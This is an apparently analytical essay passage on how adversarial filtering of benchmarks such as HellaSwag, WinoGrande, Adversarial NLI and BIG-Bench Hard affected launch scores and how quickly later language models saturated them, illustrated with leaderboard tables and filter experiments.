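The human checks then made the test easier again. On the video captions, the filter had pushed BERT down to 25.5%, but humans managed only 60%, since some of the surviving wrong endings were perfectly sensible. Workers replaced those over several rounds, and the builders kept the questions with the clearest answers. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's rose too, reaching 51.7% on the final test. (Part of BERT's gain may come from longer fine-tuning.)

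Across both sources, BERT-Large scored 47.3% at launch, GPT 41.7%, ESIM+ELMo 33.3% and humans 95.6%. BERT-Large had the highest score of the three models, although the builders had chosen the wrong answers to fool it. If its failures had been mostly bad luck or peculiar to BERT, other models should have overtaken it immediately, as in the examples of selection on noise. The builders had trained BERT afresh and tested it on questions outside its training set, so 47.3% is a fair launch score in that sense.

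The comparison with GPT was less clearly fair. GPT had written the wrong endings, so they were text to which it assigned high probability. The two strongest models at launch, BERT-Large and GPT, had both shaped the test. BERT-Base, a smaller version of BERT-Large, came close behind GPT with 40.5%, and no other model got above 37%. It was not yet known how a strong model unrelated to BERT or GPT would do.

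### The filter experiment

To estimate how hard HellaSwag would be for later models, its builders made new versions of the WikiHow questions with weaker filtering models and tested BERT-Large on them as a stand-in for a future model. People did not check these versions.

A filter based only on style, like SWAG's, barely reduced BERT-Large's accuracy. BERT-Large scored 63% when the researchers filtered with BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When they filtered with BERT-Large itself, its score before the human checks was about 41%.

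Zellers and colleagues concluded that using a stronger model than the filter helps but is not enough to solve the task, which is reasonable given a score of 63% when humans get over 90%. But the 22-point difference matters more for predicting how fast scores should rise after release. The same model, BERT-Large, scored that much higher simply because a smaller model had chosen the wrong answers.

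Suppose HellaSwag's builders had only had BERT-Base and had published the version they filtered with it. BERT-Base might have scored around 40% at release, if it did about as badly on that version as BERT-Large did on the version filtered with BERT-Large. When BERT-Large came out, it would have scored 63%, more than 20 points higher. On SWAG, which was filtered without either model, BERT-Large scored 5 points higher than BERT-Base, and on GLUE it scored 2.5 points higher.

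So the experiment implied that the next model after BERT-Large would probably make a large jump on HellaSwag, whether or not its developers knew about the benchmark. BERT-Base and BERT-Large were trained on the same text in the same way, so they probably share many weaknesses. A model trained differently would share fewer of them, so its jump could be even larger than the experiment implied.

### From RoBERTa to GPT-4

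The next model arrived 67 days after HellaSwag's first leaderboard entries. The table combines the official leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues with later scores from two websites that collect published results, OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag* and LLM Stats' *HellaSwag*. The official scores come from a test set with hidden answers. Many of the others probably come from the public validation set, which most developers used, so small differences between rows mean little.

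| Date | Model | Overall | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| January 2021 | MUPPET | 86.4% | – | – |
| October 2022 | ELECTRA-Large, with extra training data | 91.5% | – | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
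| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | 87.4% | – | – |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | – | – |
| – | Humans | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

Most of the rise came in the first two months. BERT-Large was 48 points below humans, and RoBERTa, from Facebook, closed 38 of them.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) describe RoBERTa as an improved way of training BERT. They kept BERT's basic design but trained it for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped one of its two training exercises. The benchmarks they list for evaluation are GLUE and two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and RACE. The news articles that made up almost half of the text came from a crawl that ended in February 2019, three months before HellaSwag came out. Facebook did fine-tune RoBERTa on HellaSwag's training questions to get the leaderboard score, but HellaSwag's builders had done the same with BERT. HellaSwag's release therefore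 probably had little to do with the improvement in the underlying model.

RoBERTa also improved on GLUE, scoring 88.5 on the public leaderboard compared with 80.5 for BERT-Large. That closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% on HellaSwag. The comparison is rough, because GLUE averages several kinds of score and the RoBERTa team made special adjustments for some of its tasks. Still, the filter experiment would lead us to expect a larger gain on HellaSwag, which was filtered using BERT.

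RoBERTa beat BERT-Large by 46 points on HellaSwag's WikiHow questions and by 23 on its video-caption questions. The WikiHow endings are about three times as long, which gave GPT about three times as many chances to make a detectable mistake. RoBERTa may have been better at noticing those mistakes, or it may have learned more about the subjects of how-to articles because it was trained on more web text. Familiarity with topics in the training questions does not explain the gain. Half the test questions belong to categories that the training questions left out, such as certain sports or household tasks, and RoBERTa improved by 38 points on those questions and by the same amount on the rest.

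Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, found evidence for the first explanation. They gave RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, only HellaSwag's endings and chose the ending whose words the model rated most predictable. This method got 50.8% right, more than BERT-Large had scored at launch with the contexts and tens of thousands of training examples. Adding the contexts raised RoBERTa's score only to 58.8%. The researchers think RoBERTa rates human writing as more predictable than GPT's because it learned from human writing. On SWAG the same method got 60.6% from the endings alone, so HellaSwag's stronger generator and filter had reduced the problem without eliminating it.

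Grover, the other model from July 2019, came from the University of Washington, where Zellers worked. Its developers certainly knew about HellaSwag, so a release effect is harder to rule out. But they had built Grover to write and detect fake news. Its largest version scored 75.4% and the next size down scored 57.2% on the same day, an 18-point gap that is another sign of a steep slope.

Researchers did then start to build on RoBERTa to improve everyday inference, which is what a release effect would involve. A team at the University of Southern California added another network to RoBERTa and scored 82.2% on HellaSwag in January 2020, and an anonymous entry scored 83.7% that February, but both scores were below plain RoBERTa's. ALUM, which took the lead in March, was a general method of making models less sensitive to small changes in their input. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language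 Models* (2020) reports that ALUM gained 0.4 points on HellaSwag and also improved results on several other language tests.

The official leaderboard shows nothing better than ALUM for the next three years, mostly because few people submitted to it, but scores continued to rise elsewhere. MUPPET, a version of RoBERTa with an extra stage of training on many tasks at once, reached 86.4%. ELECTRA-Large got 86.9% after fine-tuning on HellaSwag, and 91.5% when it was also trained on DiscoSense, a newer commonsense benchmark. That 4.6-point improvement is the clearest gain in the series from work on this kind of question in particular, though it depended on the publication of a different benchmark.

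GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with ten worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on the benchmark. OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark, since it reported the score when it released the model. By then many developers were using HellaSwag to check their models during training, so it may have influenced GPT-4 in ways that outsiders cannot see. GPT-4 may also have been trained on many of the WikiHow articles that supplied correct endings. It beat humans on the WikiHow questions but not on the video-caption questions. However, RoBERTa had also done much better on the WikiHow questions, so that pattern alone does not show that GPT-4 had memorized the answers.

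A year later, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 93.3%. Scores were too close to the maximum to tell such models apart, and the official leaderboard closed to submissions in November 2024.

### A forecast of 100,000 GPU-years

The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much computing power it would take to solve the benchmark. It plotted the accuracy of existing models against the time each would have taken to train on one RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card at the time, and extended the trend to human accuracy. The result was a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. The paper called this a rough estimate and made it conditional on algorithms not improving in the meantime.

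RoBERTa closed most of the gap to the human score within ten weeks, and GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of that score in less than four years, even though such a figure suggests the benchmark would take decades to solve.

Yet the amount of computation in the forecast was not absurd. An RTX 2080 Ti can do about 1.3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second at ordinary precision. If training uses a third of that, as OpenAI assumed when it calculated the computation for GPT, a billion hours comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on trends in computing power, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations on some 24,000 A100 chips. The two figures are surprisingly close, but this is partly luck, because the graphics card has a faster, less precise mode that would make the forecast several times larger, and GPT-4 benefited from many improvements in algorithms.

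The forecast did not show how soon somebody would use that much computing power. At the same one-third efficiency, 24,000 A100s need only about three months for the job. Developers bought far more computing power because larger models were getting better at almost everything, and HellaSwag probably had little influence on that decision.

The forecast also assumed the slope would stay the same. None of the existing models was stronger than the filtering model, so the trend came entirely from the range where the filter had made progress look slow. A trend line through those points could not predict the jump that the builders' own filter experiment suggested.

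### What the models had solved

HellaSwag's builders wrote that future models might answer its questions by using spurious patterns. Seven years later, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) checked how many such patterns there were. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of the model's judgements with those of two sets of human annotators. In most cases the model agreed well with at least one set.

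At least one wrong option was utterly implausible in 85.1% of questions. One such option was to improve the colour of a car seat with a choice of vinyl, vinyl, vinyl or vinyl. Grammatical mistakes or typos appeared among the wrong options in 68.6% of questions, but in the right option in only 24.1%. Such faults make questions easier, because a model can rule out badly written endings.

Other faults make questions harder. According to the annotations, 8.0% of questions have more than one correct option and 1.1% have a wrong answer key. If each question in the first group has two equally good options, a model will get about half of them wrong and lose 4 points. Including the wrong keys, the practical ceiling is about 95%, close to the scores of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the human voters. This estimate is rough, since the annotations may contain mistakes and the official scores come from different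 questions. But it suggests that the remaining errors are mostly in the benchmark and that the top models had saturated it.

The researchers also removed the context or replaced it with Latin filler text. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the context was gone. All ten models in one comparison could answer the same 18% of questions without it.

That 68% figure doesn't prove that models ignored the context, because even a careful reader might choose the same ending without it, particularly if the other three are nonsense. The change in accuracy is more informative. When the researchers scored each ending separately by its probability, Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, got 84% right with the context and 62% without it. When they showed all four options to OLMo 2, which is about the same size, and asked it to pick one, its accuracy fell from 86% with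 the context to 50% without it. Larger models did use the context, but they could also get at least twice the chance score without it.

Models might also do well without the context because they had seen the questions in training. The researchers think this is not the main explanation, because wrong answers also often stayed the same when the context was removed, and memorised answers should be right. They also found that how closely a validation question resembled the nearest training question made no significant difference to whether the answer changed. They could not rule out memorisation in models whose training data is secret.

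So a high HellaSwag score shows that a model can tell a sensible human continuation from three that a 2018 language model wrote. That takes both some knowledge of the world and an ability to recognize bad writing. The score does not separate the two, so its rise does not measure common sense alone. Chizhov and colleagues still think HellaSwag gives a useful signal in combination with other tests, and a model that scores near 95% is certainly better with language than one that scores 47%.

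### How much the filters explain

SWAG's filter explains little of the rise in SWAG scores. A filter of the same type barely lowered BERT-Large's score in the later experiment, so BERT would probably have scored only a little higher on SWAG without the filter. The launch score was low mainly because the available models were weak, and it rose because GPT and BERT were much better models that could also recognise the older generator's text. SWAG's builders had chosen a task that was hard for the models of mid-2018, when the next generation was already in development.

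On HellaSwag, the filter accounts for much more of the gain, and the WikiHow questions give a rough lower limit. BERT-Large scored at least 70% on them before filtering, so a later model could have gained at most 30 points on the unfiltered version. RoBERTa gained 46 points on the filtered version, so at least 16 of those points exist only because the filter had lowered BERT's starting score. If BERT's unfiltered score was nearer 80%, the middle of the reported range, the figure is at least 26. These numbers would shift somewhat if the unfiltered questions had gone through the same human checks.

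The filter does not explain why a model as good as RoBERTa existed by July 2019. RoBERTa needed ten times as much text as BERT and a better training recipe, which its developers found by testing on other benchmarks. On unfiltered WikiHow questions, BERT-Large might have been close to the top score on the day of release, so filtering delayed HellaSwag's saturation somewhat, as the arithmetic in the previous section would suggest.

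If releasing HellaSwag sped up progress, it most plausibly did so in the later, slower part of the curve. Once HellaSwag had become a standard test, developers could use it to choose training data and settle design questions. Chizhov and colleagues believe it had a large influence of this kind, but they do not estimate how many points it added. Scores took more than three years to rise from RoBERTa's 85% to GPT-4's 95%, so any influence during that time did not cause the earlier steep rise for which HellaSwag is known.

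## What WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI show about different filters

HellaSwag used a filter to choose the wrong answers to its questions. WinoGrande, from 2019, instead threw out whole questions whose answers simple classifiers could predict, and Adversarial NLI, from the same year, paid people to keep writing items until a model got one wrong. RoBERTa closed most of the gap to human accuracy on HellaSwag in ten weeks, but models took years to make comparable progress on WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI.

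### How AFLite chose WinoGrande's questions

The Winograd Schema Challenge (2011) is a test of common sense with 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to say what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, language models scored around 90% on a version of the test. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that the models were using accidental clues, and built *WinoGrande* (2019), a much larger test in the same style.

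Crowd workers wrote about 77,000 questions, in pairs like the trophy example. Other workers checked them, and 53,000 passed. The builders then applied a filter called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set those questions aside.
2. Use this lightly trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding.
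3. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the embeddings. Each one learns from a different random 10,000 questions and then predicts the answers to the rest.
4. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were right. Of the questions that score 75% or more, discard the 500 with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a pass removes fewer than 500 questions.

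The classifiers are linear, so they only add up weighted numbers and can do little reasoning. If they can predict the answer from the embedding, the question probably contains a pattern that runs through much of the dataset. In one pair that AFLite flagged, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A model can answer both by matching "weak" to the person described negatively and "strong" to the person described positively.

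AFLite cut the 47,000 questions to 12,282, of which 1,767 form the test set. It often removed only one question from a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining questions have lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. This weakens the original design, in which a model that always chose the trophy would get one question right and the other wrong.

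### WinoGrande's scores

RoBERTa had the best model score on WinoGrande at launch, 79.1%, compared with 64.9% for BERT, 94.0% for humans and 50% for guessing. The gap to humans was 15 points, compared with 48 on HellaSwag. RoBERTa came first even though the filter used its embeddings, because the fully trained network could learn much more than the filter's linear classifiers.

The launch score depended heavily on the training questions. RoBERTa and BERT both scored at chance when trained only on the 9,248 training questions that had survived the filter. But RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 questions drawn at random from a larger training set, which included those AFLite had discarded. If the builders had not released the discarded questions, WinoGrande might have launched at about 50%. A developer who later found suitable training data could then have gained 25 points or more with the same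 model.

Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report scores on an unfiltered test set, but we can roughly estimate them with the formula for discarded items. AFLite removed 74% of the questions. RoBERTa's score on the full set would be about 95% if it could answer all of the removed questions, and about 91% if it could answer 95% of them. In either case, the unfiltered version would have looked nearly solved at release.

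By early 2022 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% on the leaderboard, within three points of humans. It scored 12 points higher than RoBERTa, but the gain would be only about 3 points on the full set if both models could answer every discarded question. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* goes further and says there had been little progress in commonsense reasoning, though the score alone isn't enough to show whether that is true.

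General-purpose models approached the human score more gradually. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4 with only a few worked examples. On Ho and colleagues' scale, WinoGrande has a shallow slope of 1, compared with about 5 for ARC-AGI. At the overall growth rate of 0.55 units a year, scores on WinoGrande therefore take about a year and a half to rise from 80% to 90%. Their formula predicts 83% for GPT-4, a little below its actual score, and 93% for GPT-5, so WinoGrande should be at or near saturation for the models of 2026.

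WinoGrande's release may also have contributed to progress by supplying training questions. RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original Winograd challenge after training on WinoGrande, compared with 83.1% after training on an older, smaller set. Adding WinoGrande also raised its score on COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects, from 86.4% to 90.6%. The COPA gain is better evidence that releasing a benchmark speeds progress than anything SWAG offered, because COPA is quite a different task. However, Sakaguchi and colleagues warn that the older tests may contain similar accidental clues, in which case the model may have learned to use them.

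### AFLite applied to an older benchmark

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran AFLite on existing benchmarks, so their results do include scores before filtering. One was SNLI, a 2015 test of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a context and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the context implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

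The researchers made three filtered versions of SNLI, with embeddings from models of different strength. The weakest was ESIM+GloVe, a close relative of ESIM+ELMo.

| Source of the embeddings | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM+GloVe | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

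RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above humans on the original SNLI, but 15 points below them on a version filtered with RoBERTa's own embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues suggest using such filtered datasets as upgraded benchmarks. A benchmark made this way would launch with a large gap between models and humans, even though the models had not changed.

The leads between models also depend on the filter. RoBERTa's lead over BERT is 1.3 points on the original and 9.6 when BERT supplies the embeddings for filtering. BERT's lead over ESIM+ELMo is 2.6 points on the original and 13.2 when ESIM+GloVe supplies them. Each lead is largest when the weaker model, or a close relative of it, is used for filtering. Both leads are below their peaks with the RoBERTa filter, even though it removed the most items and the multiplier in the earlier arithmetic implies that removing more should widen the leads.

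Suppose somebody had used BERT to filter SNLI in late 2018 and published the result as a new benchmark. BERT would have scored 62% at launch. RoBERTa would have scored almost 10 points higher the following summer, even though it was hardly better than BERT on the unfiltered items.

Worse training may explain part of the fall in all these scores, because the researchers filtered the training examples too. The smaller number of examples was not the main problem, since randomly cutting the training set to the same size lowered RoBERTa's score by only 4 points. But WinoGrande showed that models can learn much less from filtered examples than from the same number of ordinary ones.

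### Writing items until a model fails

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new items to fool a model, because they wanted a benchmark that would last longer than GLUE had. They showed a crowd worker a passage and one of the three labels, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The model answered immediately, and if it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model, and only confirmed failures went into the development and test sets.

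One worker saw a passage about the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and wrote that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. The model labeled this a contradiction. The official answer is that the passage implies the statement, which was right in 2019 but is wrong if a model calculates the films' ages from today's date.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started again. In rounds 2 and 3, they used several copies of RoBERTa-Large and picked one at random for each attempt, to keep the writers from exploiting the quirks of one copy. Round 3 also added passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to articles to the Wikipedia text of the earlier rounds.

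| Round | Filtering model | Test items | Filtering model's score | Launch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 1,000 | 0.0% | 73.8% (RoBERTa) |
| 2 | RoBERTa-Large, several copies | 1,000 | 19.3% | 50.7% (XLNet) |
| 3 | RoBERTa-Large, several copies, with more training data | 1,200 | 20.4% | 48.3% (XLNet) |

The RoBERTa copies could score above zero because an item had to fool only one of them. They still scored below the 33% expected from guessing, so they must have shared many weaknesses.

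Everything the workers wrote, including the attempts that failed to fool the model, is the closest thing to an unfiltered counterpart. In round 2, the model's answer matched the writer's label on 83% of these examples, and the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 8%. So the model was usually right even when people were trying to trick it, although it scored 19% on the test set.

Round 1 of Adversarial NLI shows how much a different model can gain from this kind of selection. BERT, trained on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, scored 0% by design. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets and none of the new data, scored 47.6%, though it was only 4 points better than BERT on MNLI. Some of the 47.6% comes from guessing, but a chart that started from BERT's score would still show a 47.6-point improvement within a single paper.

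Training on the new data raised RoBERTa's score further, to 73.8% on round 1, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. But on the last two rounds, a version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses, and never the passages, did almost as well, scoring 46.3% and 42.8%. Most of the full model's margin over guessing therefore came from habits in how people wrote the hypotheses. The new data also seemed to teach something more general, because RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6% when its training included Adversarial NLI.

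### How long Adversarial NLI lasted

The table gives later scores, mostly from HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, which collects published results. The date for InfoBERT, a modified RoBERTa, comes from Papers With Code 2's *Natural Language Inference on ANLI test*.

| Date | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
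| October 2019 | XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| October 2020 | InfoBERT | 75% | – | – |
| 2022 | PaLM 540B, after further training on its own answers | – | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | 73.1% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| 2023 | T5-3B, prompted for explanations | 81.8% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored almost exactly at chance on Adversarial NLI, while the largest closed nearly half the gap between chance and the best score on round 3. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and none exceeded 70% on the round 3 development set. These were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the developers' best products might have done better.

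The top score on round 3 therefore rose by about 20 points in roughly its first three years, compared with 38 points in ten weeks on HellaSwag. If the frontier was gaining 0.352 units a year, the pace between XLNet and PaLM 2-L corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. That estimate is very rough, because XLNet was trained on the benchmark's own data and PaLM 2-L was given only one example in its prompt, but it is still far below the slope of 4 in the earlier examples.

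So filtered benchmarks do not always saturate quickly, even when filtering has pushed the strongest available model below chance. Adversarial NLI fits the earlier arithmetic, in which filtering delays saturation and the pace afterwards depends on the slope. Round 1, which was filtered with the weakest model, was also the easiest for later models.

The slope was probably shallow because people found many different ways to fool the models. Nie and colleagues hand-labelled 500 development items per round by the kind of reasoning they needed. Some required reasoning about numbers or dates, some about wordplay or what a speaker implied, and more than half required outside knowledge. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended the labelling to the whole development set for all three rounds. No single skill would solve most of these items,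 whereas recognising machine-written text helped a lot on HellaSwag.

Developers clearly paid Adversarial NLI little attention, which may also explain the slow rise in scores. Madaan and colleagues write that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper reported a score on a benchmark of this type, though HyperAI's list shows at least one more, PaLM 2. The highest score in the table comes from a method developed specifically for Adversarial NLI, using a model with only 3 billion parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion. With more work of that kind, scores might have risen sooner.

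*CLUES* (2021), a collection of tests for learning from few examples, left out Adversarial NLI partly because the benchmark's filter biased it against RoBERTa. Others still use the benchmark for small models, as *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) does with round 2. Scores in the high 60s and 70s come from models of 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the best models perform in 2026. Today's best models may have saturated the benchmark without anyone publishing the result.

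### The penalty for the filtering model

If a filter lowers the score of the model used to build it more than the scores of other models, the launch score understates what the frontier can do. Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They filtered four benchmarks (SNLI, MNLI and two tests of commonsense reasoning) with AFLite, using each model's embeddings in turn, and scored all 18 models on each filtered version. Unlike Le Bras and colleagues, they filtered only the evaluation items, not the training data, so the results show the effect of the harder test by itself.

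Stronger filtering models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. Scores fell less on the commonsense tests, where most models stayed well above chance.

The order of the models changed as well. Phang and colleagues ranked the 18 models on each full benchmark and compared each model's rank with its rank on the version filtered using that model. Nearly all fell, typically by several places, and none rose. Some movement was inevitable on MNLI and SNLI, where the harshest filters squeezed scores into such a narrow range that a few items could change the order. But random shuffling would have moved some models up, particularly those near the bottom.

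Bad luck, as in the example of selection on noise, does not explain the penalty either. The researchers fine-tuned the models they scored separately from the ones that supplied the embeddings, and a fresh copy of the same pretrained model still ranked lower than usual.

Their rank comparison covers only the filtering model, but Adversarial NLI offers some evidence about related models. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI had no part in filtering rounds 2 and 3, yet it scored 25.4% and 22.1% on them, below chance and below BERT's 28.9% and 28.8%, even though RoBERTa did better than BERT on ordinary items. Phang and colleagues retested a range of models on the benchmark and also found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those rounds, while most others were near chance.

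Filtering items against one model can create the appearance of progress. Suppose two models from different developers each solve 800 of 1,000 items. They solve 700 of the same items, and each solves 100 that the other misses. A builder with access only to the first model discards the 800 items it solves and keeps the other 200. The first model scores 0% on these, and the second scores 50%. If the second model comes out a month after the benchmark, the top score jumps by 50 points, even though the two models did equally well on the original 1,000 items. If the builder had filtered with the second model instead, the first would have led by 50 points.

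This kind of jump happens mainly when the first capable model from a different family arrives. Later models can improve further only by solving items that both families miss, so the first rise after release is the most suspect. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

AFLite also tends to keep items that people disagree about. Annotators agreed with the official label 88.5% of the time on the full MNLI set, but only 73.2% of the time on the items left by the strongest filter. Some of those items may just be difficult, but any that are ambiguous can delay saturation, as wrong answer keys do.

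### What a score on such a test means

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers were using results from adversarial tests to make language models look worse than they were. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score 0% on a test made up of its mistakes, so we can learn almost nothing about how capable it is from its absolute score. People disagree about many inference items, so even a careful human could score 0% on a test made up of items where they differed from the majority.

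Bowman's complaint was partly about how researchers cite such results. Talmor and colleagues (2020), for example, used results from Adversarial NLI to claim that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that the items had been selected because models failed them. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He thought AFLite didn't guarantee a score of 0%, because it relies on weak classifiers, but could still distort absolute scores by any amount.

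Le Bras and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view the year before, arguing that filtered scores are more accurate because ordinary benchmarks contain clues that inflate the results. They had good evidence of such clues, since RoBERTa got 72% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. But human scores also fell by 10 points on the harshest version, and they acknowledge that their filter may discard items that are genuinely easy. RoBERTa's ability at inference probably lies between its 92.6% before filtering and its 62.6% after.

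Bowman limited his argument to absolute scores and treated comparisons between models as a largely separate matter. His work with Phang suggests that comparisons can also be misleading, at least when one of the models being compared was used to filter the examples.

His argument applies equally to a rise in scores. If BERT's 0% on round 1 of Adversarial NLI did not mean that it was incapable of inference, then RoBERTa's 47.6% did not mean that a model had suddenly gained half of that ability, since BERT was already getting 87% of MNLI right.

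## How BIG-Bench Hard was chosen from tasks that models had failed

WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI selected individual questions, while BIG-Bench Hard, released in October 2022, selected whole tasks on which models had done worse than people. Scores on it rose by 17 points before its release.

### From 209 tasks to 23

BIG-Bench Hard's tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection by 450 authors at 132 institutions. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced BIG-bench, describes 204 tasks on subjects from linguistics to software development, with a focus on those that seemed beyond the language models of the day. Human raters did every task to provide a baseline. Google's PaLM soon beat the average rater on 65% of the tasks, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022).

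Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, at Google and Stanford, wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were really beyond the models' ability. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists their selection rules in order. *Big-Bench Hard*, an unsigned wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, also gives the number of tasks left after each step, but starts from 209 tasks instead of 204.

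| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All BIG-bench tasks | 209 |
| Drop tasks with more than three subtasks | 187 |
| Drop tasks with fewer than 103 examples | 130 |
| Drop tasks without a human score | 85 |
| Drop tasks that use neither multiple choice nor exact matching | 78 |
| Drop tasks on which the best earlier model beat the average rater | 36 |
| Drop 13 more after reading them | 23 |

Only the fifth of these cuts, from 78 tasks to 36, depended on how models had scored. The four before it were practical.

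The last cut removed 13 tasks, all of which models had failed. According to the wiki, some needed very specialised knowledge or impractically long solutions, some were ambiguous, and some did not suit the prompting method that the team planned to test. So BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks that models had failed but that looked as if they might be solvable with a better prompt, rather than simply the hardest tasks in BIG-bench.

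BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions. Its tasks include naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, working out whether a logical formula is true, and spotting sarcasm (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

### The same models with a different prompt

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing time that a tester uses to get an answer from a model. Suzgun and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt, both of which began with three solved examples of the task. In the answer-only version, each example gave just the question and the answer. In the chain-of-thought version, each example also included the steps in between, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering.

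They ran both on PaLM and on two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex. The average human rater scored 67.7%.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Tasks above the average rater, answer only | Tasks above the average rater, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 52.3% | 65.2% | 6 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| InstructGPT | 51.8% | 68.4% | 4 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Codex | 56.6% | 73.9% | 5 of 23 | 17 of 23 |

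The step-by-step counts are in Synced's report, and the other figures come from the wiki.

The release of BIG-Bench Hard cannot have caused this rise, because the same paper introduced the benchmark and reported the rise, using the same models throughout. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had described the technique that January. BIG-bench was already public and might have influenced how developers trained the three models, but that cannot explain a difference between two prompts given to the same model. Yet someone who plotted the earlier model results and then Codex's 73.9% would see models overtake the average person almost at once.

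Most of Codex's gain came from tasks that a fixed procedure can solve. Its average on these 11 tasks rose from 45.9% to 74.4%, and its score on one of them, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, rose by 60 points. On the 12 tasks that depend more on language or knowledge of the world, its average rose only from 66.4% to 73.5%, and its scores on some, including the sarcasm task, stayed the same or fell.

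The task selection probably made the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting look larger than it would have on BIG-bench as a whole. The original chain-of-thought paper suggests that the method helps most when a task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and larger models have done little better than smaller ones on the task. Removing every task that a large model had already mastered tends to leave tasks of this kind, and removing those that didn't suit the method raises their proportion further.

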